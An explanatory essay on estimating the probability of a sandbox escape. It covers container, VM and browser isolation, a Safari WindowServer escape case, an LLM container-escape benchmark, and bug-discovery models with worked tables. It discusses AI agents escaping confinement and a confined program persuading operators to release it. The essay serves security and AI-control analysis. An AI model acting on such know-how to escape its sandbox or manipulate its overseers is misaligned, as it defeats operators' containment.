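# How the chance of a sandbox escape depends on the attacker's power to find bugs

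## What does it mean to give a sandbox escape a probability?

A sandbox is an environment that runs a program while restricting what the program can read, change or contact. Web browsers use sandboxes to run code from pages that nobody has vetted. Cloud companies use them to keep customers' programs separate, and developers of AI agents (systems in which a language model writes and runs commands by itself) usually run the agents in one. An escape happens when the confined program reads, changes or contacts something the sandbox should have blocked.

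A sandbox consists of software, hardware and settings, and it confines a program only as far as these are correct. Because nobody knows every flaw in a large system, the owner of a sandbox can seldom say whether a program could escape. The owner instead has to ask how likely a given attacker is to escape after a given amount of searching for flaws.

### What does the confining

A container relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the whole machine, to confine the program inside it. Docker, a widely used container system, uses several features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces hide the processes outside the container from those inside it. Control groups limit memory and processor time, which stops one container from using up what others need but doesn't stop it from reading their data. Capabilities split the administrator's power into small permissions, and Docker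 grants only a short list of them. But the container shares this kernel with its host, and O'Reilly's *Docker security* calls the shared kernel a single point of failure, since one flaw in it could let a process out. Settings matter as much as code, because a user may share the host's entire file system with a container, and the program inside can then alter any file on the machine without exploiting a bug.

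A virtual machine gives the program its own complete operating system, the guest, running on simulated hardware. This also counts as sandboxing under *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, which covers the isolation of guest operating systems from one another. The arrangement is explained in *Security Model*, part of the documentation for gVisor, a sandbox that puts an extra layer between containers and the host kernel. When the guest reads from its virtual disk, a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor reads from a real file. The confined program cannot pass its own arguments to the host kernel, but it still influences the host indirectly, and the code that simulates devices can be complicated enough to have bugs.

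Browsers confine individual processes. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, divides the browser into a privileged process, called the broker, and restricted processes, called targets. On Windows, the process that draws a page runs with an access token that grants access to almost nothing. The broker acquires nearly every resource the page needs and passes it to that process, and the operating system denies access to the rest.

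### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake in a program. Most bugs don't harm security. A vulnerability is a condition that lets someone break a security policy. *Vulnerability*, a page by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists software defects, configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems among its causes. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting that may create a vulnerability in code that works as its programmers intended. An exploit is an attack that uses a vulnerability.

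The security firm RET2 went through these steps when it looked for a way out of the sandbox in Apple's Safari browser. It found a bug in WindowServer, the service that draws windows on a Mac's screen, where a check meant to reject large numbers let negative ones through. The bug was a vulnerability because sandboxed Safari processes could send messages to WindowServer, which runs with nearly full control of the system, and a negative number could make it write to memory where it should not. In most programs, the same bug would at worst cause a crash. Using the stray write to take control of the service required an exploit, which was a separate and rather difficult piece of work. Apple has since fixed the flaw.

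The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the sandbox to hold. NIST's definition of a *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy, and the Docker example shows that configuration belongs there too. The attack surface is the part of the trusted base that the confined program can reach with its inputs. In the Safari case, it included about 600 WindowServer functions that a sandboxed process could call. The size of a system is only a partial guide to the chance of escape, because a flaw in code that the program cannot reach, even indirectly, gives no way out.

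The defender can address known flaws by patching and configuring the sandbox carefully. The uncertainty comes from latent bugs, which are flaws that would help an escape but that the defender doesn't know about. These include unnoticed configuration mistakes, because an attacker can use them just as well as coding errors.

### An attacker who is already inside

Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) introduced Chrome's sandbox as protection for when an attacker has already exploited the browser and can run arbitrary code. Getting that far requires an exploit, so a full attack on a browser is usually an exploit chain, a sequence of vulnerabilities that the attacker must use together. An AI agent doesn't need that first exploit, because its operator lets it run code inside the sandbox as part of its job.

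*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of container escapes, sets out this threat model in detail. The attacker starts with a command line inside the container, in most tasks with administrator rights there. It knows that it is in a container and that the aim is to get out, but not which flaw will let it. Nobody watches for suspicious behaviour, so it does not need stealth. It succeeds when it reads a file on the host. Because the attacker starts inside, search effort excludes the work of getting in and counts only what the attacker uses from then on, whether measured in hours, tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), test runs or money.

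The model leaves out much, most importantly people. A confined program might persuade an operator to let it out, and Marchand and colleagues exclude this kind of persuasion from their tests. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) treats bribery and blackmail as attacks like any other, and measures the effort of bribery by the size of the bribe. It also notes that bribery fits poorly into a model of search, because the attacker makes the whole effort at once. A probability that covers only technical flaws understates the risk from a program that can also persuade its operators.

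Marchand and colleagues note that risk depends on motive or intent as well as on capability, but they measure only capability, by telling the model to escape. An escape probability of 40 per cent under such instructions is therefore the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a model seldom tries to escape, the chance of an escape in ordinary use could be far lower.

The model also leaves out two smaller things, back doors that a malicious developer planted in advance and monitoring. Littlewood and colleagues set back doors aside for simplicity, having called their effect on security in operation a hard problem that might be better treated separately. The model doesn't include monitoring directly, but a guard who notices the attack and stops it limits how much effort the attacker can spend.

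### What the probability is about

A sandbox escape can be given a probability because we don't know everything about the system, even though a system with fixed code and settings either has a way out or has none. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a first-person account, describes a similar objection to early work on software reliability. Many experts held that software fails deterministically, because people make errors and the errors cause the failures. The reply was that someone who knew everything would need no probabilities, but there are far too many possible inputs and programs for anyone to know them all.

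Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system "perfect" if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs. A perfect sandbox, by analogy, is one that no amount of searching can open. Littlewood and Rushby also separate uncertainty in the world, such as how a coin will land, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether the coin is fair. Tossing the coin repeatedly reduces only the uncertainty about whether it is fair.

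We are uncertain about a sandbox partly because we don't know which bugs it has. A complete inspection would settle the matter if anyone could carry one out. Littlewood and Rushby also offer a way to read this ignorance as a frequency, by considering all the programs that the same kind of team, with the same methods and checks, might have written for the same task. A 30 per cent chance that a sandbox has a way out then means that about three in ten sandboxes made this way would have one.

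The other source is chance in the attacker's search. RET2 found the WindowServer flaw by flipping random bits in the messages the service received and leaving the machine to run overnight. The flaw was there all along, but another night's random changes might have missed it. Language models also take different paths when they attempt the same task twice, so one attempt may fail where another succeeds.

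The owner and the attacker may assign different probabilities to an escape. Littlewood and colleagues observe that an attacker chooses which attacks to try but does not know how the system will respond, while even an owner who knew every flaw would be unsure which attacks were coming. They imagine a third observer who knows everything and whose knowledge could in principle be used to check the owner's estimates. The owner's probability is the one that matters when deciding whether to run a program, and it is formed in advance from incomplete knowledge of both the bugs and the attacker's search for them.

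### Effort and capability

Reliability engineers usually ask how likely a failure is within a given time. Littlewood and colleagues saw that time is the wrong measure for deliberate attacks, since a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. They proposed asking instead for the probability that a system resists an attack of a given effort. They treated how much effort attackers will spend in a year as a separate question.

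Their notion of effort was broad and took in the attacker's experience and ability along with money and elapsed time. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* describes a similar mixture of education, skill, computer time and working hours. For a dispute about intelligence it helps to pull these apart. Let E stand for search effort, what the attacker spends on looking for bugs. Let c stand for capability, meaning how much the attacker finds per unit of effort and which bugs it can find at all. The quantity of interest is then

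P(E, c) is the chance that an attacker of capability c has escaped the sandbox by the time it has spent effort E. This assumes the attacker is already running code inside the sandbox and is trying to leave.

The two sources of uncertainty each supply a factor:

The probability of a sandbox escape, P(E, c), is the chance that a usable way out exists multiplied by the chance that the attacker finds and uses one within effort E, if one exists.

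Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) made the same split for aircraft software in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. If p is the probability that the software has no fault, and f is the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight, then the chance of surviving n flights is p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the chance of survival never drops below p, even over the hundreds of millions of flights that a successful type of aircraft may make. The division into two terms also applies to sandboxes, but the figures for aircraft do not, because an attacker looks for faults.

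Because the probability of survival has that floor, the probability of escape has a ceiling. This ceiling is the probability of escape with unlimited effort, and it equals the chance that a usable way out exists. A flaw that one attacker could never recognise may be obvious to another, so the ceiling may depend on c.

### A constant rate and independent bugs

Calculations of this kind usually make the simplifying assumption that the discovery rate is constant, which means that if a bug is present, each unit of effort has the same chance of finding it, however much searching has already been done. Suppose that a sandbox has one bug that allows an escape, and that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding it in each hour. The chance of missing it for 100 hours is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of finding it is about 63 per cent. If the owner thinks there is only a 30 per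 cent chance that the bug exists, the chance that the attacker finds it within 100 hours falls to 30 per cent of 63 per cent, or about 19 per cent.

| Hours of search | Chance of escape if the bug is certainly there | Chance of escape if there is a 30% chance that it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 200 | 87% | 26% |
| 300 | 95% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 30% |

The second assumption is that finding or missing one bug does not change the chance of finding another. If two such bugs are certainly present, the chance of missing both in an hour is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, and the chance of finding at least one within 100 hours is 87 per cent. This is the same as the chance of finding a single bug within 200 hours. If separate attackers are also independent, a hundred of them searching for an hour each are as likely to find a bug as one who searches for a hundred hours.

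Littlewood and colleagues doubted both assumptions. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes the success rate fall over time, but they also learn about the system from their failures, which makes it rise. For example, a person who works through 100 possible passwords without repeating any is certain to succeed by the last, whereas a constant 1 per cent chance per guess would give only a 63 per cent chance of success. The two effects might roughly cancel, making a constant rate a fair approximation, but Littlewood and colleagues left that to experiment. They equally doubted that many small attacks could be treated as equal to one large one.

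### Two opposed claims

Their paper also raised, but did not settle, the question that the rest depends on: as the attacker's effort grows without limit, does the chance that the system holds fall to zero or level off above zero?

One claim is that escape becomes close to certain as attackers grow smarter. On this view, every sandbox in practical use depends on so much code and so many settings, nearly all made by fallible people, that some way out almost surely exists. Those who have looked for it have lacked the skill to find it. A more capable attacker finds known kinds of flaw faster and also thinks of kinds that no defender has imagined, so the number of usable bugs grows with the attacker's intelligence. For a high enough c, P(E, c) then approaches one even when E is small, so a sandbox delays weaker programs but hardly delays the strongest.

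The opposing claim is that good engineering keeps the probability of escape below one for any attacker, however intelligent. An attacker can find a way out only if one exists, and designers can influence whether it does. They can shrink the trusted base, as small virtual machines do, or prove parts of it correct, as the builders of verified kernels have done. They can also use defence in depth, placing several barriers so that an attacker needs a long chain of flaws, all of which must exist. On this view, P(E, c) levels off below one as E and c increase, and careful design can make that level low.

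## What does the simplest model with a finite set of hidden bugs predict?

Suppose that a sandbox contains N latent bugs, any one of which is enough for an escape. As in the earlier examples, the attacker finds each bug independently and at a constant rate. That rate, r, is the same for every bug, and the attacker can exploit a bug as soon as it finds it. None of this is quite true of a real sandbox, but this is the simplest case in which we can work out an escape probability from start to finish.

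### A known number of bugs

The easiest quantity to calculate is the chance that the attacker finds nothing. For a single bug, this chance shrinks by the same proportion with every unit of effort, so after effort E it is exp(−rE), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. At 1 per cent an hour, this gives the same 37 per cent after 100 hours as before. An attacker with nothing to show for its search has missed all N bugs. Because the finds are independent, the chances multiply, and the chance of missing everything is exp(−NrE). The chance of at least one find, and so of an escape, is

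P = 1 − exp(−NrE)

The chance of an escape depends only on the product of the number of bugs, the attacker's speed at finding each one and the hours of search. Ten bugs that the attacker finds at a rate of 0.1 per cent an hour each are exactly as dangerous as one bug that it finds at 1 per cent an hour. In both cases the average wait for a first find is 100 hours. Doubling any of the three quantities has the same effect, so you can't tell from the time a successful attack took whether the sandbox had many obscure bugs or a few easy ones.

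As the attacker's effort grows without limit, P approaches one if N is at least one and stays at zero if N is zero. The ceiling on P can therefore lie strictly between zero and one only if the owner doesn't know N.

### An unknown number of bugs

A large program has thousands of places where a mistake could occur, and each has a small chance of containing one that an attacker could use. If these mistakes occur independently, the number of bugs roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. With 1,000 places and a 0.3 per cent chance in each, the mean number of bugs, m, is 3. The chance of exactly n bugs is exp(−m) × mⁿ/n!, and the chance of none is exp(−m).

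Let F(E) be the chance that the attacker has found a given bug by effort E, if the bug is there. With a constant rate, F(E) is 1 − exp(−rE), but the next steps work for any F. If there are n bugs, the attacker misses them all with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. Weighting this by the Poisson chance of n bugs and adding up over every n gives exp(−m) × exp(m(1 − F)), which simplifies to exp(−mF). The chance of escape is then

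P(E) = 1 − exp(−mF(E))

As effort grows without limit, F(E) approaches one and P(E) approaches a ceiling of 1 − exp(−m), which is the chance that the sandbox has at least one usable bug. The table uses a discovery rate of 1 per cent an hour for each bug.

| Hours of search | m = 0.1 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 9% | 25% |
| 100 | 6% | 47% | 85% |
| 300 | 9% | 61% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |

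A mean of 0.1 describes a sandbox so carefully made that ten like it would have about one usable bug between them. Even an attacker with unlimited time fails against such a sandbox nine times out of ten, because there is usually nothing to find. With a mean of 3, the chance of escape has a ceiling of about 95 per cent. It reaches half of that ceiling after about 24 hours, compared with 67 hours to reach half of the lower ceiling when m is 0.1, because the attacker usually has several bugs to find and needs only one.

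The ceiling falls slowly at first as a sandbox improves. Halving the expected number of bugs from 3 to 1.5 lowers the ceiling only from 95 to 78 per cent, while halving it from 0.1 nearly halves the ceiling. To lower the ceiling to 1 per cent, the builders must reduce the expected number of usable bugs to about one per hundred sandboxes.

In this model, a more capable attacker that only finds the same bugs faster reaches the same ceiling sooner. At ten times the rate, 100 hours of work takes 10. The ceiling rises only if the attacker can also use bugs that a weaker one could never recognise, because m is then larger for that attacker. The disagreement between the two claims about intelligence is therefore about how large m is and how much it grows with capability.

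### How much depends on the prior

The owner has to choose m before anyone attacks, and the available figures allow a wide range of values. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010), a paper on whether open or closed source code is safer, cites studies that put the number of errors at 0.25 to 0.3 per thousand lines and the share that affect security at 1 to 12 per cent. For a trusted base of 200,000 lines, the lowest pair of figures gives a mean of 0.5 security errors and the highest gives 7.2. If every security error allowed an escape, the ceiling would be 39 per cent with the lowest pair and 99.9 per cent with the highest. The figures in the paper's own example, 0.3 errors and 5 per cent, give a mean of 3 for this base. Only some security errors would let a confined program out, so the right m is lower than these means, but the figures don't show by how much.

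The shape of the prior matters too. In every row of the next table, the owner expects three usable bugs on average, and the attacker again finds each bug at a rate of 1 per cent an hour.

| What the owner believes about N | After 1 hour | After 100 hours | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 3.0% | 95% | 100% |
| Poisson with mean 3 | 2.9% | 85% | 95% |
| Poisson, but with m itself uncertain around 3 | 2.9% | 65% | 75% |
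| 90% chance of none, 10% chance of 30 | 2.6% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, m follows an exponential distribution, which allows for both very clean and very buggy sandboxes. After an hour, the four owners agree almost completely, because the chance of an early find is roughly the mean number of bugs multiplied by the small chance of finding each. But their ceilings range from 10 to 100 per cent, because the chance that an unlimited search succeeds depends only on the chance that N is zero. The average number of bugs does not determine that chance, and an owner learns very little about it from a short test.

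An owner who is unsure of m should therefore average the escape probabilities rather than the values of m. If m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3, the ceiling is the average of 9.5 and 95 per cent, or about 52 per cent. Putting the average m of 1.55 into the formula would give 79 per cent, which is too high.

### Where the model comes from

These formulas were in use before they were applied to security. In 1972, Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first software reliability growth models, which describe how a program fails less often as testers find and fix its faults. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2013) lists the model's assumptions. The program starts with a fixed number of faults, N, and each causes failures at the same constant rate, independently of the others. Programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure, without introducing a new one. The program's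 failure rate is therefore proportional to the number of faults left.

With ten faults and a rate of 1 per cent an hour for each, the testers wait 10 hours on average for the first fault. They wait another 11 hours for the second, because only nine faults remain, and 100 hours for the tenth after finding the ninth. With N faults, each found at rate r, the chance of waiting longer than E for the first is exp(−NrE), the same formula as for a known number of bugs. The assumption of perfect repair matters a good deal to a software company but not to a sandbox attacker, who needs only the first fault and finishes the attack before anyone repairs it.

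Other assumptions fit an attacker less well. *Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski–Moranda Software Reliability Model* (2011) lists the assumption that each fault is as likely to turn up in real operation as it was in testing. An attacker deliberately chooses inputs that ordinary users would not, so a rate measured in routine testing is a poor guide to r. The assumption that all faults have the same rate is also doubtful, because obvious faults tend to turn up early and subtle ones late. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) describes this pattern in a later model by Littlewood.

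In 1979, Goel and Okumoto redefined N as the number of faults that testers would expect to find in unlimited time. In their model, the number found by time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean N(1 − exp(−rt)). *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) gives the general version, in which the mean is a × F(t), where a is the expected number of faults and F(t) can have various shapes. The chance of finding no faults by time t is then exp(−aF(t)), so the escape formula for an unknown number of bugs is this model with m in place of a.

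One of those shapes allows for a slow start, such as when an attacker must first learn how a system works. It replaces 1 − exp(−rE) with 1 − (1 + rE)exp(−rE). With m = 3 and a rate of 1 per cent an hour, the chance of escape after 10 hours drops from 25 per cent to 1.4 per cent. The ceiling stays at 95 per cent because a slow start delays the discovery of bugs but doesn't remove any.

Pai calls the 1972 and 1979 models mathematically equivalent because the average number of bugs found follows the same curve in both. But they give different chances of escape. An attacker with unlimited effort always escapes if N, the number of hidden bugs, is exactly 3, but fails about one time in twenty if 3 is only the mean of N.

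They also differ on how many bugs remain after testing has revealed ten, the question that opens *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, by Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh. If the program started with exactly 12 bugs, two are left. If the starting number was instead Poisson with a mean m of 12, and testing had a five-in-six chance of finding each bug, the expected number left is also two, but it would still be two if testing had found fifteen bugs, or none. This holds only if the owner is sure of m. In practice the owner isn't, and finding many bugs is a reason to think that m was larger than expected.

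All these models predict new faults from the timing of old ones. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) criticizes the papers behind them for rarely discussing how much of the code the tests covered, or whether the tests resembled what customers do. According to Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002), the early models measured time in calendar days until Musa argued in 1975 for measuring the processor time a program had used. This simplified the models and improved their predictions.

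### From faults to vulnerabilities

Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, tested whether such curves describe the discovery of security flaws. They fitted five models to the running totals of known vulnerabilities in three operating systems. One was the Goel-Okumoto curve, which the security researcher Eric Rescorla had already applied to vulnerabilities. Another was their own logistic model, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the product of the number of vulnerabilities already found and the number remaining. This gives an S-shaped curve, in which discovery speeds up as a system becomes popular and attracts attention, then slows as users move to a newer system and fewer flaws remain.

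The logistic curve fitted all three systems. The Goel-Okumoto curve fitted Red Hat Linux 6.2 and Windows XP but did not fit Windows 95, where discovery had already levelled off. The two models gave very different estimates of the total number of vulnerabilities.

| System | Known vulnerabilities | Estimated total, Goel-Okumoto | Estimated total, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 50 | 5,630 (poor fit) | 49 |
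| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 118 | 5,630 | 125 |
| Windows XP | 88 | 5,629 | 108 |

For Windows XP, both curves passed the statistical test, but their totals differ by a factor of about fifty. While the running total is still rising in a nearly straight line, the Goel-Okumoto formula is close to N × r × t, so the data determine only the product of N and r. A few easy flaws would produce nearly the same data as a great many hard ones. The fit also returned almost the same total for three different systems, which suggests that the total came from the fitting procedure rather than the systems. A good fit to past discoveries is therefore weak evidence about N, which a ceiling depends on.

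Alhazmi and Malaiya acknowledged other limits. Four of their five models assume steady effort over time, although researchers and criminals both prefer popular targets. The logistic model accounts for this only indirectly, through its shape. An earlier model of theirs measured effort by how long computers had spent running the system. It fitted very well, but the data it needs are hard to collect. The models also assume that all vulnerabilities are equally serious and randomly located in the code.

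A more basic assumption is that the pool of bugs is finite and nobody adds to it. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, accepts this for stable software but not for systems whose owners keep releasing new code, updating third-party components and changing settings. A ceiling calculated for one version of a sandbox does not apply to the next. If each of thirty releases brings an average of 0.1 new usable bugs, and an attacker can search each release without limit, the chance of an escape is only 9.5 per cent for each release, but the chance of at least one escape across all thirty is 1 − exp(−3), or 95 per cent.

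### Finding one bug or finding them all

In all these calculations the attacker needs to find only one bug, but a defender who wants to make the same system safe has to find them all. Härtig and colleagues built a simple model to compare the two tasks. Each ball in an urn stands for a piece of the program, such as a block of code or an input. Most balls are white, and each error has a ball of its own colour. Every attacker draws one ball at random, looks at it and puts it back. The defenders do the same with a separate urn.

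If there are e errors and one draw has a chance p of hitting any particular one, a single attacker finds some error with probability ep. With a attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − ep)ᵃ. In the slides for their talk, Härtig and colleagues use 20 errors and a 1 per cent chance of finding each, which gives one attacker a 20 per cent chance of finding something. At least seven attackers are needed for a 75 per cent chance. Seven have a chance of about 79 per cent (1 − 0.8⁷), and six have about 74 per cent.

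The other side needs 424 defenders to have a 75 per cent chance of finding all 20 errors. The probability that they all miss a particular error is 0.99^424, or about 1.4 per cent, so the chance that they find all 20 is roughly 0.986^20, or 75 per cent. Most of their effort goes on the last few errors, when nearly every draw turns up a white ball or an error that somebody has already found. On average, it takes five draws to find the first error and about 360 to find all 20.

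The asymmetry comes entirely from the number of errors. If the program had only one, attackers and defenders would each need 138 people for a 75 per cent chance of success. Each additional error makes the task easier for attackers and harder for defenders. Because the example assumes exactly 20 errors, a large enough crowd of attackers is practically certain to succeed. Their chance of success would level off below 100 per cent only if there were some chance that the program had no errors.

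Härtig and colleagues present this static model partly to show what goes wrong. They call it a bold assumption that errors are spread evenly, because complicated code may contain more of them, although they cite research in which the number of lines in a file predicted its errors well. They also assume that anyone who draws a coloured ball recognises it, but many searchers lack the expertise to do so.

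Härtig and colleagues' main objection is that the model lets each attacker and defender search only once. Both sides can succeed or both can fail, so their chances of success need not add up to one. With 7 attackers and 424 defenders, both sides succeed about 59 per cent of the time, and the model doesn't show which succeeded first. Real attackers and defenders keep searching, and the defenders don't have to find every error at once if they find each one before the attackers do. Härtig and colleagues therefore replaced the single search with a race between the two sides. The objection is weaker for the attackers' chance of success when a confined program searches a single version of a sandbox that nobody patches during the search.

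## How does it matter that some bugs are far harder to find than others?

The calculations so far used the same discovery rate for every bug in a sandbox, but real bugs' rates differ enormously. Some bugs crash a program within seconds of random testing, while others go undiscovered for years because only a rare combination of inputs triggers them.

One reason some bugs are far harder to find than others is that programs branch. An input reaches a given line of code only if it takes the right branch at every decision on the way, so the chance of reaching that line is the product of the chances at each decision. Products of many varying factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) tested this in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, on a program of over 10,000 lines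 written for the European Space Agency. The rates at which its blocks of code ran were close to log-normal, and the blocks containing 28 known faults ran at rates much like the rest.

They also cite figures for seven operating system products from IBM and Stratus, where the natural logarithm of the rate at which each fault shows up had a standard deviation between about 2.6 and 3.5. With a standard deviation of 3, a fault that is one standard deviation easier to find than the median shows up about 400 times as often as one that is one standard deviation harder to find. These rates come from ordinary use rather than from attacks, but an attacker who feeds inputs to a program has to get through the same branches.

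### Quick finds and a long tail

Suppose a sandbox has ten bugs. An attacker finds each of five easy ones at a rate of 10 per cent an hour and each of five hard ones at 0.01 per cent an hour. After 50 hours, it has almost certainly found all the easy bugs and probably none of the hard ones. Over the next 10,000 hours, it finds about three more. If every bug instead had the average rate across all ten, 5 per cent an hour, the attacker would almost certainly find them all within 200 hours.

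Each bug's discovery rate stays constant during the search, but the easy bugs are found first, so the hard ones make up a growing share of those left.

When there are many bugs, a gamma distribution is a convenient description of how their rates vary. The density at rate r is proportional to r^(a−1) × exp(−br), and the mean rate is a/b. Here b sets the scale in hours, and a small value of a means that many bugs have rates close to zero.

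A bug with rate r stays unfound after effort E with probability exp(−rE). To average over all bugs, we multiply the density by exp(−rE) and integrate, which simply replaces b with b + E in the exponent. The integral of r^(a−1) × exp(−br) over all positive r is a constant divided by b^a, so the new integral is the same constant divided by (b + E)^a. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of bugs still unfound:

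(b/(b + E))^a = (1 + E/b)^(−a)

The next table compares bugs that are all found at a rate of 1 per cent an hour with bugs whose rates follow a gamma distribution with the same mean (a = 0.1 and b = 10). The chances of escape are based on the same assumption as before, that the number of usable bugs follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3.

| Hours of search | Bugs found, equal rates | Bugs found, gamma rates | Chance of escape, equal rates | Chance of escape, gamma rates |
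|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 25% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 21% | 85% | 47% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 37% | 95% | 67% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 95% | 78% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 60% | 95% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

If the gamma column is plotted against hours, from zero to 100,000, the curve rises steeply to 37 per cent in the first hundredth of the graph's width, then slowly to 60 per cent over the rest. If each step along the axis instead multiplies the effort by ten, the curve looks fairly steady, with rises of 6, 15, 16, 13 and 10 points.

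The chance of escape has a ceiling of 95 per cent in both cases, but with gamma rates the attacker is still well below it after 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, of continuous search. Most of the protection at that point comes from the difficulty of finding the bugs that exist. This is weaker than the protection of having no bugs, because it depends on the attacker's ability to find them.

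### Why the failure rate falls as one over time

If all bugs were equally likely to cause a failure, a program's failure rate would fall exponentially as testers fixed them. Adams, who studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s, found a much slower decline. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) set out to explain this slower decline in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*. After t tests of a large system, the chance that the next test fails is roughly K/t, for some constant K.

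If testers fix each bug as soon as they find it and add no new ones, the rate at which they find bugs can only fall. Suppose they have spent effort E and now find bugs at a rate of R per unit of effort. The rate was never lower than R, so they must have found at least R × E bugs. They can't have found more than the N bugs that were there at the start, so R is at most N/E.

The other half is that R × E stays close to a constant K over a wide range of effort. Brady and colleagues argue for this with methods from thermodynamics, but it doesn't hold for a program with a single bug or one whose bugs are all equally hard to find. The law requires the density of bugs to be close to K/r, which puts the same number of bugs in every tenfold band of difficulty. Testers then find about 2.3 × K new bugs each time they multiply their total effort by ten. Adams's data fit this pattern for the harder bugs,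 though the density fell off faster among the easier ones. The gamma distribution in the table also comes close, since its rate of new finds eventually falls as 1/E^1.1.

The law also applies to an attacker who has found nothing. If the number of bugs follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that this attacker succeeds in the next hour equals the rate at which testers would find a new bug if they had fixed every bug they had found up to that point. With K = 1, the chance is about 1 per cent per hour after 100 hours without success, and about 0.01 per cent per hour after 10,000.

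*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) applies the result to security flaws. After ten minutes of testing, we might find a bug that takes ten minutes to find on average, and after half an hour, perhaps one that takes 42 minutes. After a million hours, we should have found nearly every bug that takes much less than a million hours to find, and the system's reliability will have grown roughly in proportion to the time spent testing.

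Bugs that are hard to find give little protection if there are enough of them. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them, but a defender who spends a million hours has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the same bug.

### A limit for any mix of bugs

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived a bound that doesn't depend on how the rates vary. Take one bug with rate r, and suppose that testers have searched for effort E. The bug is still there with probability exp(−rE), and if it is, it causes failures at rate r. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

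r × exp(−rE)

An easy bug contributes little because the testers have almost certainly removed it. A very hard one contributes little because it seldom shows itself. To find the worst case in between, we differentiate with respect to r, which gives (1 − rE) × exp(−rE). This is zero when r = 1/E, so the most dangerous bug is one that takes as long to find, on average, as the testers have already spent. Putting r = 1/E back into the formula gives 1/(eE), and N bugs together contribute at most

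N/(eE)

With three bugs and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound is about 0.11 per cent an hour. This is a factor of e tighter than the limit of N/E from counting. Like the Jelinski-Moranda model, it assumes that bugs are repaired immediately and perfectly, and that later inputs resemble those used in testing. It also limits only the average failure rate. A bug with the worst rate has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the testing, and if it survives, the actual failure rate is 1/E.

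The later paper *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extended the bound to a further period of use, which here can stand for an attack. If the attacker searches for as long as the testers did and in the same way, the chance that the testers miss a given bug and the attacker then finds it is at most 25 per cent. The limit rises to 72 per cent if the attacker puts in ten times the testers' effort, and to 95 per cent with a hundred times. If there was only a 10 per cent chance that the bug existed in the first place, these limits fall to 2.5, 7 and 9.5 per cent, and no amount of further searching can raise them above 10 per cent.

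### What fuzzing campaigns found

Fuzzing means testing a program automatically with large numbers of generated inputs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked how many more bugs a fuzzer finds when it has more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. The largest set had 263 programs totalling 58 million lines of code. Another had 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, so they could count how many vulnerabilities the fuzzer had rediscovered at any time.

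They simulated hundreds of machines by dividing the recorded times, instead of running the fuzzers on that many. A bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so the results overstate how much extra machines would help an attacker. Because the simulation only divides times, the results apply equally to longer searches on a single machine.

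Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of vulnerabilities, so finding each further one required multiplying the number of machines, not adding a fixed number. The amount of code that the fuzzers reached followed the same pattern, and sometimes the returns were even worse. In a 45-minute campaign on the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight on one measure. However, coverage of libxml2, a library that reads XML files, suddenly began to rise faster, and a three-month campaign showed two straight stretches with different slopes.

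Finding the same bugs sooner was far easier. With 512 machines, the time needed to produce a crash in 166 of the LibFuzzer campaigns fell from almost six hours to under a minute. But the method guarantees this speedup, because it divides the recorded times by 512.

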